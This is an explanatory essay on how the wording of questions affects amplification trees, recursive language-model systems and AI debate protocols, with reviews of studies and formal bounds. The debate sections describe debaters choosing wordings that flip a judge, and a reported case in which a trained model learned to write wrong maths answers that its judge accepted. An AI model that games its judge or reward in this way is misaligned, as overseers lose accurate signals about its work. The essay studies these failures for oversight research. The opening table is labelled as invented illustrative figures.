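The table adds invented results for the other arms. The five runs of the original wording also serve as the unchanged rerun.

| Arm | Agreement with the same wording | Agreement between wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | 92% | – | – |
| Root reworded, new decomposition | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
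| Root reworded, decomposition fixed | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| Leaves reworded, decomposition fixed | 95% | 89% | 6 points |

When the decomposition is fixed, the leaves get the same questions as before, so the 4 points lost by rewording the root must come from the root node, which reads the new wording as it combines the subanswers. The other 10 of the 14 points come from the decomposition. The new wording led the model either to ask about different things or to ask about the same things in different words. Rewording the leaves costs 6 points, so phrasing could account for a good part of the 10.

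Each arm needs its own reruns as a baseline. Fixing the decomposition raises agreement between reruns from 92% to 95%, because the model can no longer split the question differently each time. If the developer compared the 91% with the 92% from the unchanged tree, they would measure the root's sensitivity as 1 point instead of 4. Even with the right baseline, the subtraction is approximate, because a new decomposition can offset or magnify a change in how the root weighs the answers.

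Some trees are harder to separate in this way. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a variant in which every node sees the original prompt as well as its own subquestion. Rewording the root then changes what the leaves read, even if the subquestions stay the same. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a fixed decomposition may also include a question that no longer makes sense, such as how many passengers a tunnel would serve when an earlier answer was that the city has ruled the tunnel out. The developer could store the earlier answers too, and test one node at a time.

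The test also takes 65,000 model calls for each arm that changes the wording, assuming 100 root questions, 50 runs per question, and a tree of 13 nodes that make one call each. The 1,125 pairs per question are not independent observations, since they come from only 10 wordings.

### The nearest published tests

No published study appears to have run the four-arm test on an amplification tree. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most research on sensitivity to phrasing has used single-turn tasks.

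*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), a study of single agents, is the closest match to rewording the root question and letting the model plan again. Zhang and Guo tested ten models, most of them small, on maths problems and on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They changed each question in five ways and compared the agent's final answer with its answer to the original. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer more often than reordered sentences, new layouts or irrelevant additions did. The difference between these two groups averaged 20 percentage points, or 11 without the Qwen models.

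Both kinds of change include rerun noise, so it should largely cancel out of the gap. A bigger concern is that some paraphrases may have changed the question, since a model with only 3 billion parameters wrote them and one with 7 billion checked them, whereas a program made the layout changes by fixed rules. Changed questions would widen the gap in the direction Zhang and Guo report, although they also ran checks with other paraphrasers and judges.

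They also examined the steps one further model, Qwen2.5 14B, took to reach its answers. Its first action stayed stable under paraphrases and synonyms, but from the second step on, its reasoning drifted further from the original run than it did after presentation changes. A developer who compares only the first subquestions of two trees could therefore conclude too early that the decompositions match.

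*Operadic consistency* (2026) compares a model's direct answer to a question with the answer it reaches through a tree of simpler questions. The experiments use the smallest possible tree, in which the answer to one question fills a blank in another. When a question has only one correct answer, a disagreement shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, even without an answer key. The comparison changes whether the model splits the question, not how the question is worded.

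### Recursive Language Models

Researchers who build trees of model calls have mostly judged them by accuracy. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) describes how developers at Ought looked for the failing part of a tree, then split it further or gave it more context. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about research papers. The developers tested the system on new questions but with the prompts they had refined, so the gains might not hold if the prompts were reworded.

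A more recent design lets the model build the tree itself. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The root model initially sees only basic information, such as the prompt's length and its first few words. It writes code to read parts of the prompt, and the code can send a passage and a question to another model call and save the reply. At depth 0 the root can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can make ordinary model calls, and at greater depths those calls can run code and make further calls.

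The table shows scores out of 100. OOLONG requires a model to classify almost every entry in a long text and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires the model to consider almost every pair of entries. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its subcalls.

| Task | Root model | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
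| OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Questions about code | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about code | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents | Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

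Recursion clearly helped on OOLONG-Pairs, especially for GPT-5. Going beyond depth 1 helped Qwen3-Coder with research but hurt it on OOLONG and on questions about code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to syntax errors in its code, since a subcall that crashes leaves the parent call without a usable answer. The smaller differences between depths may be due to chance, because OOLONG has only 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs only 20.

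These experiments kept the wording of each task fixed, but they suggest that the decomposition depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task. On OOLONG, adding examples of earlier runs to the system prompt improved both the root's first attempt at a decomposition and its final score, even when the examples had nothing to do with the task. Qwen3-Coder also needed a warning against making too many subcalls, because without it the model could make thousands for a basic task. These changes altered the prompt's content and did not just paraphrase it, but they show how much a template can affect the shape of a tree.

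The paper also contains a prompt that would stop nodes from rewording each other's questions. The root must have a model list the subproblems and copy each one "VERBATIM", then insert earlier answers word for word into later questions. It must also check each answer before using it, for instance by asking again with rephrased instructions and accepting the answer only if both replies agree.

Zhang and colleagues give this prompt in an appendix and did not use it for their main results. They used it only in one version of an experiment on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made up of linked subproblems. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% as a recursive model and 65.6% as a recursive model with this prompt. On the maths problems, the figures were 26.0%, 5.6% and 32.0%, so recursion without the prompt did much worse than no recursion.

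Copying the questions may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from those of the prompt's many other instructions, including one that forbids the root from doing any maths itself. Verbatim copying is also only possible when the original problem already contains its subquestions. "Which design is better?" contains none, so a model has to write them itself.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Without recursion, both models scored 100% at finding a number hidden in a long text. DeepSeek's score fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, and Kimi's fell to 90% at both depths. On OOLONG, DeepSeek scored 0% without recursion, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2, while Kimi scored 86.6%, 60.0% and 55.0%.

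Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The evidence for a difference between depths 1 and 2 is weak, because each condition had only 20 questions and one run. DeepSeek's drop from 85% at depth 1 to 70% at depth 2 is a difference of three questions. Its drop from 100% without recursion to 70% at depth 2 is harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek's 0% on OOLONG is misleading, because Wang found that it had worked out the answers but written long explanations instead of using the required format. The rise to 42.1% may therefore reflect format more than reasoning.

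The individual failures are more informative. In one run at depth 2, DeepSeek was asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text, but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. "Magic numbers" has a well-known meaning in physics, and somewhere in the recursion the model lost the context that gave the term a different one. In another run, Kimi returned a line of code that would have printed the answer, rather than the answer itself. A parent node that needed a number couldn't have used the code.

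### A million steps without an error

The best evidence that a very long series of model calls can be reliable comes from MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly using the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

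MAKER runs its model calls in a chain rather than a branching tree, and each call handles a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model returns its move and the new positions, and a program puts these into the next prompt.

For each move, MAKER keeps asking until one reply is three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is correct with probability p, only one wrong reply competes with it, and errors are independent. If the winner has to lead by k votes, the correct reply wins with probability

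1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the chance of getting all s moves right is this number to the power of s. If one reply in 1,000 were wrong, a system without voting would have almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. It would have a 35% chance with a lead of two votes, and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three.

Errors weren't fully independent: the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. MAKER therefore also discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, without trying to repair it. This mattered most for the moves where both votes were wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

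One move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong replies for that move, and in both the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated the bottom disk as the top one. Something about the prompt made this misreading likely each time. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt in such cases, but they didn't try it.

The puzzle is a favourable case. A program fixes the decomposition in advance and every prompt includes the strategy, so the model doesn't have to choose the subquestions. Each move has one right answer, so the program can count votes by looking for identical replies. The calls also pass positions to each other as lists of numbers, which leave little room for rephrasing. In the transit tree, a model does have to choose the subquestions, and two sensible replies about the risks of a tunnel might not share a single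 sentence. MAKER therefore shows that voting can remove nearly all the effect of rerun noise when the steps are fixed and easy to check, but it doesn't test the effect of rewording the prompts.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to amplification, because the model itself split multiplication problems into two parts. Further calls voted on which split to use and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This tests decomposition by a model, though answers to multiplication problems are still easy to compare.

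### Faults between nodes

A tree can fail even when every leaf answers its question correctly. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tested a system in which a main agent splits a question, other agents search for the answers, and a separate model writes the final reply. One question asked for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, the 7th Earl of Eglinton. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main agent, the system asked who his father was, then who his father's mother was, and got the right answer. With the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the system first asked who his mother was. The searcher found her correctly, but the main agent then asked for her parents, and the final answer was wrong.

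Rewording only the leaves wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because the searcher was already answering them correctly. Rewording the root as "Who was his father's mother?" might have, because that wording nearly states the right decomposition, and a model that misreads "paternal grandmother" could break it down correctly. But if the developer kept the old subquestions, the system would still look up the wrong side of the family. The developer also needs some questions with known answers, to catch mistakes that persist however the questions are worded.

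Across 3,869 questions, replacing the 1.7B main agent with DeepSeek while keeping the small searcher raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. Replacing the searcher with DeepSeek too raised it only to 41.8%. This second comparison used a strong main agent, which may write easier subquestions, but the paper reports a similar pattern with weaker main agents. When the main agent was a Qwen3 model with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using a searcher of the same size instead of the 1.7B one changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +4.3 points.

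Cai and colleagues conclude that decomposition is the bottleneck. That seems broadly right for these questions, but the main agent also reads the searchers' reports and decides when to stop, so decomposition may not account for the whole gain. Their result still gives a developer with a limited testing budget a reason to test the nodes that split questions first.

Meaning can also get lost between a node that asks a question and the node that reads it. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having one model describe an arithmetic expression in words, without mathematical symbols, and a second model try to recover the expression from the description alone. "A plus B times C", for example, could mean (A + B) × C or A + (B × C). A subquestion about "the cost of construction and maintenance over thirty years" has the same problem, because the thirty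 years might apply to both costs or only to maintenance.

The test covered every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 expressions. The best pair, with GPT-5 writing the descriptions and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading them, recovered 92.9% of the expressions. Gemini recovered 88.7% from its own descriptions, so using one model throughout a tree doesn't guarantee the most accurate communication between nodes. The four strongest models averaged 74.7% across all their pairings. With descriptions written by these four, success fell from 88% for expressions with three operations to 71% for those with eight.

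At least 73.6% of all failures were writing failures, meaning that none of the 16 readers could recover the expression from the description. Weak writers account for most of this figure. When one of the four strongest models wrote the description, 60% to 97% of the failures were reading failures, though many of the readers were small models. The method counts a description as faithful if even one reader recovers the expression, so some ambiguous descriptions count as reading failures.

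To find out how much of the loss came from ordinary language, Suau and colleagues also gave the readers the expressions in structured formats that show which parts belong together. Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters then recovered 85% to 88%, 18 to 20 percentage points more than with the best writer's prose.

These conditions were harsher than in most trees, because the models couldn't use symbols or reason before answering, and the researchers didn't tune the prompts. But arithmetic made the errors easy to catch, since a program could check whether the recovered expression was equivalent to the original. There is no comparable check for a question about the risks of a tunnel. If a developer stores such a question for the test arms that use a fixed decomposition, any ambiguity stays in the stored text and can go unnoticed.

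## Debate with a judge whose verdict depends on wording

In a debate, nobody has to run the whole tree, because the debaters follow a single path down to a claim that the judge can check. Researchers have proved theorems about when this favours the honest side. The theorems treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes in a string of symbols and returns an answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, write it as a function

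O: {0,1}ˡ → {0,1},

which assigns "yes" (1) or "no" (0) to every string of l bits.

As with Christiano's definition of considered judgment, nothing requires the oracle to give two paraphrases the same answer. Suppose a judge says "yes" to "Will the tunnel probably go over budget?" and "no" to "Is the tunnel likely to cost more than planned?" The theorems still hold for each string, because they define the correct outcome by the judge's answers to the exact strings in the debate. By that definition, debates over the two wordings both end correctly but with opposite verdicts, so the verdict depends on how the question is worded.

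Sometimes the exact wording should matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. But the forecast for a tunnel shouldn't depend on whether the question is phrased with "over budget" or "more than planned".

Theorists have proposed four conditions that limit how much changed judgments can alter a debate's final result. They were mostly concerned with mistakes and dishonest debaters, but the same conditions also show when a debate is robust to paraphrase.

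### Rewording as a change of oracle

The 2023 paper gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher writes a plan to find the relevant studies, drop those with clear flaws, and analyse the rest. One debater, Alice, carries out the plan and writes down every step. Where a step needs human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, she states the probability that a person would say "yes", perhaps ¾. The other debater, Bob, can stop the debate at any step he thinks is wrong. A verifier then puts that step to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to ¾.

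The raters' answers can vary at random, so the theory already allows for noise between reruns. But it doesn't average over wordings, because all the raters read the same string.

Small changes in the oracle can add up over a long plan, so the theorem needs a limit on how fast they do. Write M[O](x) for the result of running plan M on question x with oracle O. The plan is K-Lipschitz at O if, for any other oracle O′,

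supₓ |P(M[O](x) = 1) − P(M[O′](x) = 1)| < K × sup_z |P(O(z) = 1) − P(O′(z) = 1)|.

Here "sup" means the largest value, taken over all questions x on the left and all oracle queries z on the right. In words, the plan's chance of answering "yes" to any question changes by less than K times the largest change in the judge's chance of answering "yes" to any query.

This definition covers rewording. Let w(z) be a paraphrase of the query z, and define O′(z) = O(w(z)). Running the plan with every query reworded is the same as running the original plan with O′ in place of O. If K is 2 and no paraphrase shifts the judge's chance of saying "yes" by more than 3 percentage points, rewording every query shifts the plan's chance of a "yes" by less than 6 points.

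The bound's weakness is that it depends on the largest shift. If a paraphrase completely flips the judge on even one query, the largest shift is 1 and the bound is K. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound gives no information when K is 1 or more. Researchers have measured average flip rates for model judges, which can't rule this out. A judge that flips 3% of its verdicts might shift a little on every question or completely on 3 questions in 100.

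The condition also affects how many queries the verifier needs, because that number is O(K²), growing with the square of K. A plan with T steps is always K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, because each step can add at most one more shift of the largest size. In that worst case the verifier would need about T² queries, far more than the plan's T steps. The verifier needs fewer queries than the plan has steps only if K grows more slowly than √T.

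The constants are large too. When K is 1, the published protocol has the verifier sample about 20 million answers to the disputed query and reject Alice's probability if it is off by 1/600 or more. Such constants are often much larger than necessary, and the version of the proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer has different ones. Still, with so narrow a tolerance, everyone has to use exactly the same wording. If Alice predicts how raters will answer one wording, but they read another that shifts their answers by one percentage point, she can lose even though she is honest.

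### Stability and obfuscated arguments

The 2023 protocol requires Alice to write out the full argument, which may be impractical for a large question. In a recursive debate she only splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob picks one to pursue. This creates the obfuscated arguments problem, in which Alice can split a false claim so that neither debater can tell which subclaim is false. For example, she might claim that a very large number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and claim that no interval contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one subclaim is false. But to find it he would have to factor the number, which may be infeasible.

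*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's task. He only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, and Alice has to pick a subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If one of Alice's q subclaims is false and Bob can't tell which, he can give each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice can't gain much by challenging these estimates, because she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

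The protocol needs decompositions that are stable. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims at a node, and suppose that something changes these answers at random, with each answer changing with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable at that node if, for every ε and every such pattern of changes,

P(the aggregation rule gives a different result) ≤ ρε.

This definition comes from the corrected version of July 2026. An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, the chance of one answer given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition limits only each answer's own probability of changing. It suits the study of wording because the bound holds whether answers change independently or together.

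Suppose a random choice of wording changes each leaf's answer with probability at most ε. Then each parent's answer changes with probability at most ρε, each grandparent's with at most ρ²ε, and the root's, after d levels, with at most ρᵈε. If ρ = 4, there are two levels, and each leaf's answer has a 1% chance of changing, the bound at the root is 16%. With three levels and a 5% chance, the bound is above 100% and gives no information.

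Stability matters for letting true claims win. Without it, Bob could dispute a correct argument by setting each probability slightly too low. The small errors could combine into a large error about the main claim, but Alice would earn little for pointing out any one of them. The proof that false claims lose doesn't use stability. If an argument depends delicately on its subclaims, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct, which the paper describes as erring on the side of safety.

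This is less reassuring when the judge is sensitive to wording, because "false" here means false according to the oracle. The theorem covers problems for which the judge would accept some proof of "yes" or some proof of "no", but never both. If a judge would accept a proof of "yes" in one wording and a proof of "no" in another, the theorem doesn't apply and guarantees nothing about which side wins.

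### How many answers it takes to reverse a claim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which makes it easier to calculate. Suppose Alice says a claim is true because most published papers on it are correct and support it, and she counts two thirds of them as support. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as support, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misreported one. The fractional block sensitivity in this example is 4.

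If Alice counts only 50 papers out of 99, one misreported paper would reverse the majority, so Bob may have to check all 50, and the value is 50.

For any aggregation rule, each answer gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, reversing the majority takes 17 changes, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the sum is about 3.9. Bob then picks papers in proportion to their weights.

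The table applies this to rewording, assuming that a new wording changes each of the 99 answers with probability 5%. The last column gives the highest chance that the result changes under any correlation among the flips.

| Alice's claim | Changes needed to reverse it | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance of reversal if flips are independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | Under 1 in a million | 19% |
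| Majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | 41% | 100% |
| All 99 in favour | 1 | 99 | 99.4% | 100% |

In the first row, the worst case of 19% occurs when flips arrive in groups of exactly 17, just enough to reverse the majority. If all 66 favourable answers flipped together instead, the majority would change 5% of the time.

In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's decomposition has a value above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and the debate continues from there. This forces Alice to avoid arguments like those in the second and third rows, which are also the most vulnerable to rewording. The protocol's guarantees are also stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, because they hold for each question, not just on average over many.

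The number of debates needed to catch a lie depends on the depth of the tree. If Alice lies about the main claim, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the lie at each level, and so at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching it after d levels. To be almost certain of catching it, he needs roughly ρᵈ log n debates, where n is the length of the question. With ρ = 4, ρᵈ is 64 for three levels and about a million for ten.

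Those repetitions become a problem when wording affects the judge at the leaves. Suppose there are three levels with ρ = 4, and an unlucky wording reverses the judge's verdict on 5% of leaf questions, independently in each debate. An honest Alice would win all 64 debates only 4% of the time, so rejecting her after a single loss would nearly always reject an honest player. The developer could count losses instead, but a lying Alice whom Bob has only a 1 in 64 chance of catching would lose 6.4% of debates, compared with 5% for an honest one. Distinguishing the two Alices reliably would take more than a thousand debates.

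Li and colleagues also prove that catching a lie takes a number of queries proportional to ρᵈ if the protocol treats the judge as a black box, so no other black-box protocol can do much better. Their proof compares a judge with an alternative judge who answers differently on a few strings. A verifier who never asks about those strings can't tell the two judges apart. These can be any strings, so the alternative judge could answer a question one way and its paraphrase the other. Real judgments are presumably less arbitrary, since people usually give the same answer when a question is reworded. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. A future protocol might, for example, make use of consistency across paraphrases.

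### Computations that tolerate some changed answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater. They assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The definition also covers computations in which one answer determines the next question. If an answer changes, the computation continues with the questions that follow from the new answer, and only the answers that someone directly altered count towards ε.

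A single model then commits to a complete list of questions and answers, with a cryptographic method that prevents later edits, and proves that the list leads to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them against human judgment. For ε = 5%, this takes 40 checks, however long the list is. If more than 5% of the answers were wrong, all 40 checks would miss the errors about 13% of the time, and repeating the procedure lowers that risk.

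Robustness is the most useful of the four conditions when paraphrases cause complete flips, because a robust computation tolerates a small number of them. The Lipschitz bound tolerates a small shift on every query but not one complete flip. If rewording flips 5% of answers on average, about 50 of 1,000 will differ, and a computation that tolerates 100 changes would probably be safe. This no longer holds if the flips are correlated, because one unlucky template could change several hundred answers at once. Robustness is also a demanding condition, since it has to hold for every input. A majority vote over 99 papers can tolerate 16 changes when 66 are in favour, but none when 50 are.

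Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with voting among nodes, this works well if the flips are independent. Rephrasing can't help when the judge answers "yes" to half of all wordings of a question and "no" to the other half, because there is no stable majority. Chen and colleagues leave formally modeling their suggestion as an open problem.

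### When a debater chooses the wording

These calculations assume the wording is random, but a debater who wants to win has a reason to search for a wording that flips the judge. If each wording has an independent probability p of doing so, the chance of finding a flip among m wordings is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, the same formula as for a tree whose leaves must all be "yes". With p = 5%, a debater who tries 20 wordings finds a flip 64% of the time, and one who tries 100 does so 99.4% of the time. The same judge would look fairly reliable in a test that used one random paraphrase per question.

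A majority vote offers much less protection if the debater also supplies the wordings. To win a vote of three, the debater needs two wordings that flip the judge. The chance of finding two is 26% among 20 wordings and 96% among 100, so the extra wordings have to come from someone with no stake in the result.

The 64% figure assumes that each new wording flips the verdict independently of the others. At the other extreme, the verdict might flip under every new wording for 5% of questions and under none for the rest. Searching for a better wording then wouldn't raise the debater's chance above 5%. A developer can find out where a judge lies between these extremes by testing it on many paraphrases of each question.

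The debater also has to know which wordings work. The theory assumes debaters can predict the judge's answers accurately, because arguing honestly requires it. The same ability would let them find a favourable wording without asking the judge. In practice, a debater may not have to search deliberately, since training that rewards wins will reinforce whatever phrasing tends to win.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested a search of this kind on people. Language models debated who had committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to make it longer, fill it with jargon, use fallacies, or put certain information first. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away. Otherwise,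 they generated a new version.

Then 369 people each judged one debate. The rewriting moved their verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The shift appeared both in debates where that side was right and in debates where it was wrong. The jargon condition is the closest to a pure change of wording, because the longer arguments contained an extra reason and the fallacies changed the reasoning. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, but none of the four conditions had a statistically reliable effect by itself.

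*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters who reach the correct verdict can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. These choices can reveal information nobody asked for. For example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe could select evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The mathematical results measure how much information such choices reveal while the verdict stays correct, so they don't show how often wording makes the verdict wrong.

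Holland and colleagues also propose a defence against debaters who bias many reported probabilities slightly in the same direction. The verifier averages the errors over a series of steps, which exposes a bias too small to notice at any one step. Averaging wouldn't catch a debater who chooses favourable wordings. If Alice picks a string that most raters will accept and accurately reports the probability that a rater accepts it, there is no error to detect.

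### Whether the opponent can object

But Bob is there to stop such tricks. If Alice describes an ordinary contingency fund as a "projected overrun", Bob can point this out and restate the question in neutral words. Liu and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because it left the opponent's turns unchanged after the rewriting, so the opponent never responded to the new style. The 8.6 points are therefore better evidence about the effect of an unanswered trick than about debate as its designers intended it.

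The formal protocols don't let Bob do this either. In the 2023 protocol he can stop the debate at a step, but the raters then read the query that Alice's transcript produced. In prover-estimator debate he only supplies probabilities, and the paper acknowledges that the protocol lacks the argument and counterargument of the original proposal. In Li and colleagues' protocol he can object that a decomposition is too sensitive, but not that a leaf question is misleading. A protocol could let Bob reword a question, but someone would then have to judge whether his version means the same thing, and that judgment might also depend on wording.

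*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an opponent helps. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that set the rewards and was not itself trained further. When the judge saw only the solution, the stronger model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic, trained at the same time, could argue against each solution, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer. The stronger model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it.

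The critic also had to be restrained. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. The right to reply therefore gives the second debater the same opportunity to exploit the judge as the first. Objecting is also easier in maths, where the critic can point to a particular false step. If Alice has only made a cost sound alarming, Bob has no false step to point to.

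In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had debaters argue for opposing statements about unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would exploit ambiguity and drift towards the same position in different words. A debater would then have nothing to object to, and the judge would be choosing between phrasings. To prevent this, the researchers required each debater to stick to one line of reasoning that matched a broader claim. They also had both debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier work had found that taking turns can favour the second speaker. Taking turns also lets the second speaker choose the last wording that the judge reads.

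An objection is only useful if the judge responds to it. In the same study, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a conversation with a single adviser who argued for one answer didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although a fall of that size could be due to chance. The study didn't vary wording, so it can't show whether any of these judges would recover from a misleading phrase once the opponent pointed it out. A direct test would let Alice choose among many wordings and compare debates in which Bob can restate the question with debates in which he can't. It would count how often the restatement brings the judge back to the answer it gives to neutral wordings.

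## What model sensitivity shows about human trees

If a model tree changes its answer with the wording, a developer could draw either of two conclusions about HCH. One is that a tree of people would depend on wording too, because people also answer differently when someone rephrases a question. The other is that a tree of people would be steadier than the model tree suggests, because models react to typos and stray spaces that people mostly ignore.

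Each conclusion holds for only some changes of wording, so the first step is to find out which changes affect people.

### How framing changes people's answers

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves no one. In the other version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and under the second there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and otherwise all 600 die. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but people tend to prefer the certain programme in the first and the gamble in the second. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in language models, puts the human effect at about 50 percentage points.

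A gap that large between two similar groups means at least half of the people would have chosen differently after reading the other version, because anyone whose choice doesn't depend on the version adds nothing to the gap. If Hugh's choice does depend on the version, and reflection doesn't change this, HCH has two considered judgments about the disease, one for each version.

One reply is that people read the two versions as meaning different things. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain programme saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second, so it's reasonable to like it better in the first. *When Half Is at Least 50%* (Mandel and Kelly, 2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which Mandel asked people how they had understood the numbers in a problem of this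 kind. Most had read them as "at least". The framing effect appeared among these people, but not among those who had read the numbers as exact.

People weren't randomly assigned a reading, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But Mandel and Kelly give good reasons to think that "at least" is a normal reading and not a careless one. They told people that it was likely, or unlikely, that half of 1,000 civilians would survive, or would die, and asked for an exact estimate. If "half" means "at least half", then "likely to survive" should produce estimates above 500 survivors and "likely to die" estimates below 500, and "unlikely" should reverse the pattern. They found this interaction in all three experiments, which included about 2,100 people. In two of them, the people whose estimates fitted the "at least" reading were better with numbers.

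If this reply is right, much of the best-known framing effect arises because the two wordings differ in meaning, like a bad paraphrase in a test of a model. A person in a question tree could avoid the problem by asking about "exactly 200 people". The reply doesn't explain every effect of wording on people, though. In written surveys, people tend to prefer options near the top of the list, even though the order doesn't change what any option means.

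Framing also has less effect when the same person sees both versions. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, review earlier work that repeatedly found this. The effect probably shrinks because people notice the connection and try to be consistent. In HCH, each copy of Hugh starts afresh and usually sees only one wording, so by default the relevant effect is the larger one, found when different people see each version. Hugh could reduce it by writing a second version of an important question and giving both to the same copy.

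Choosing a Hugh who is immune to framing would be hard. Aczel and colleagues gave people different versions of the same bias tasks, with 1,279 participants in one study and 527 in another, and found that the versions weren't interchangeable. Someone who resists the disease problem might still be swayed by a different story with the same structure.

### People and models facing the same changes

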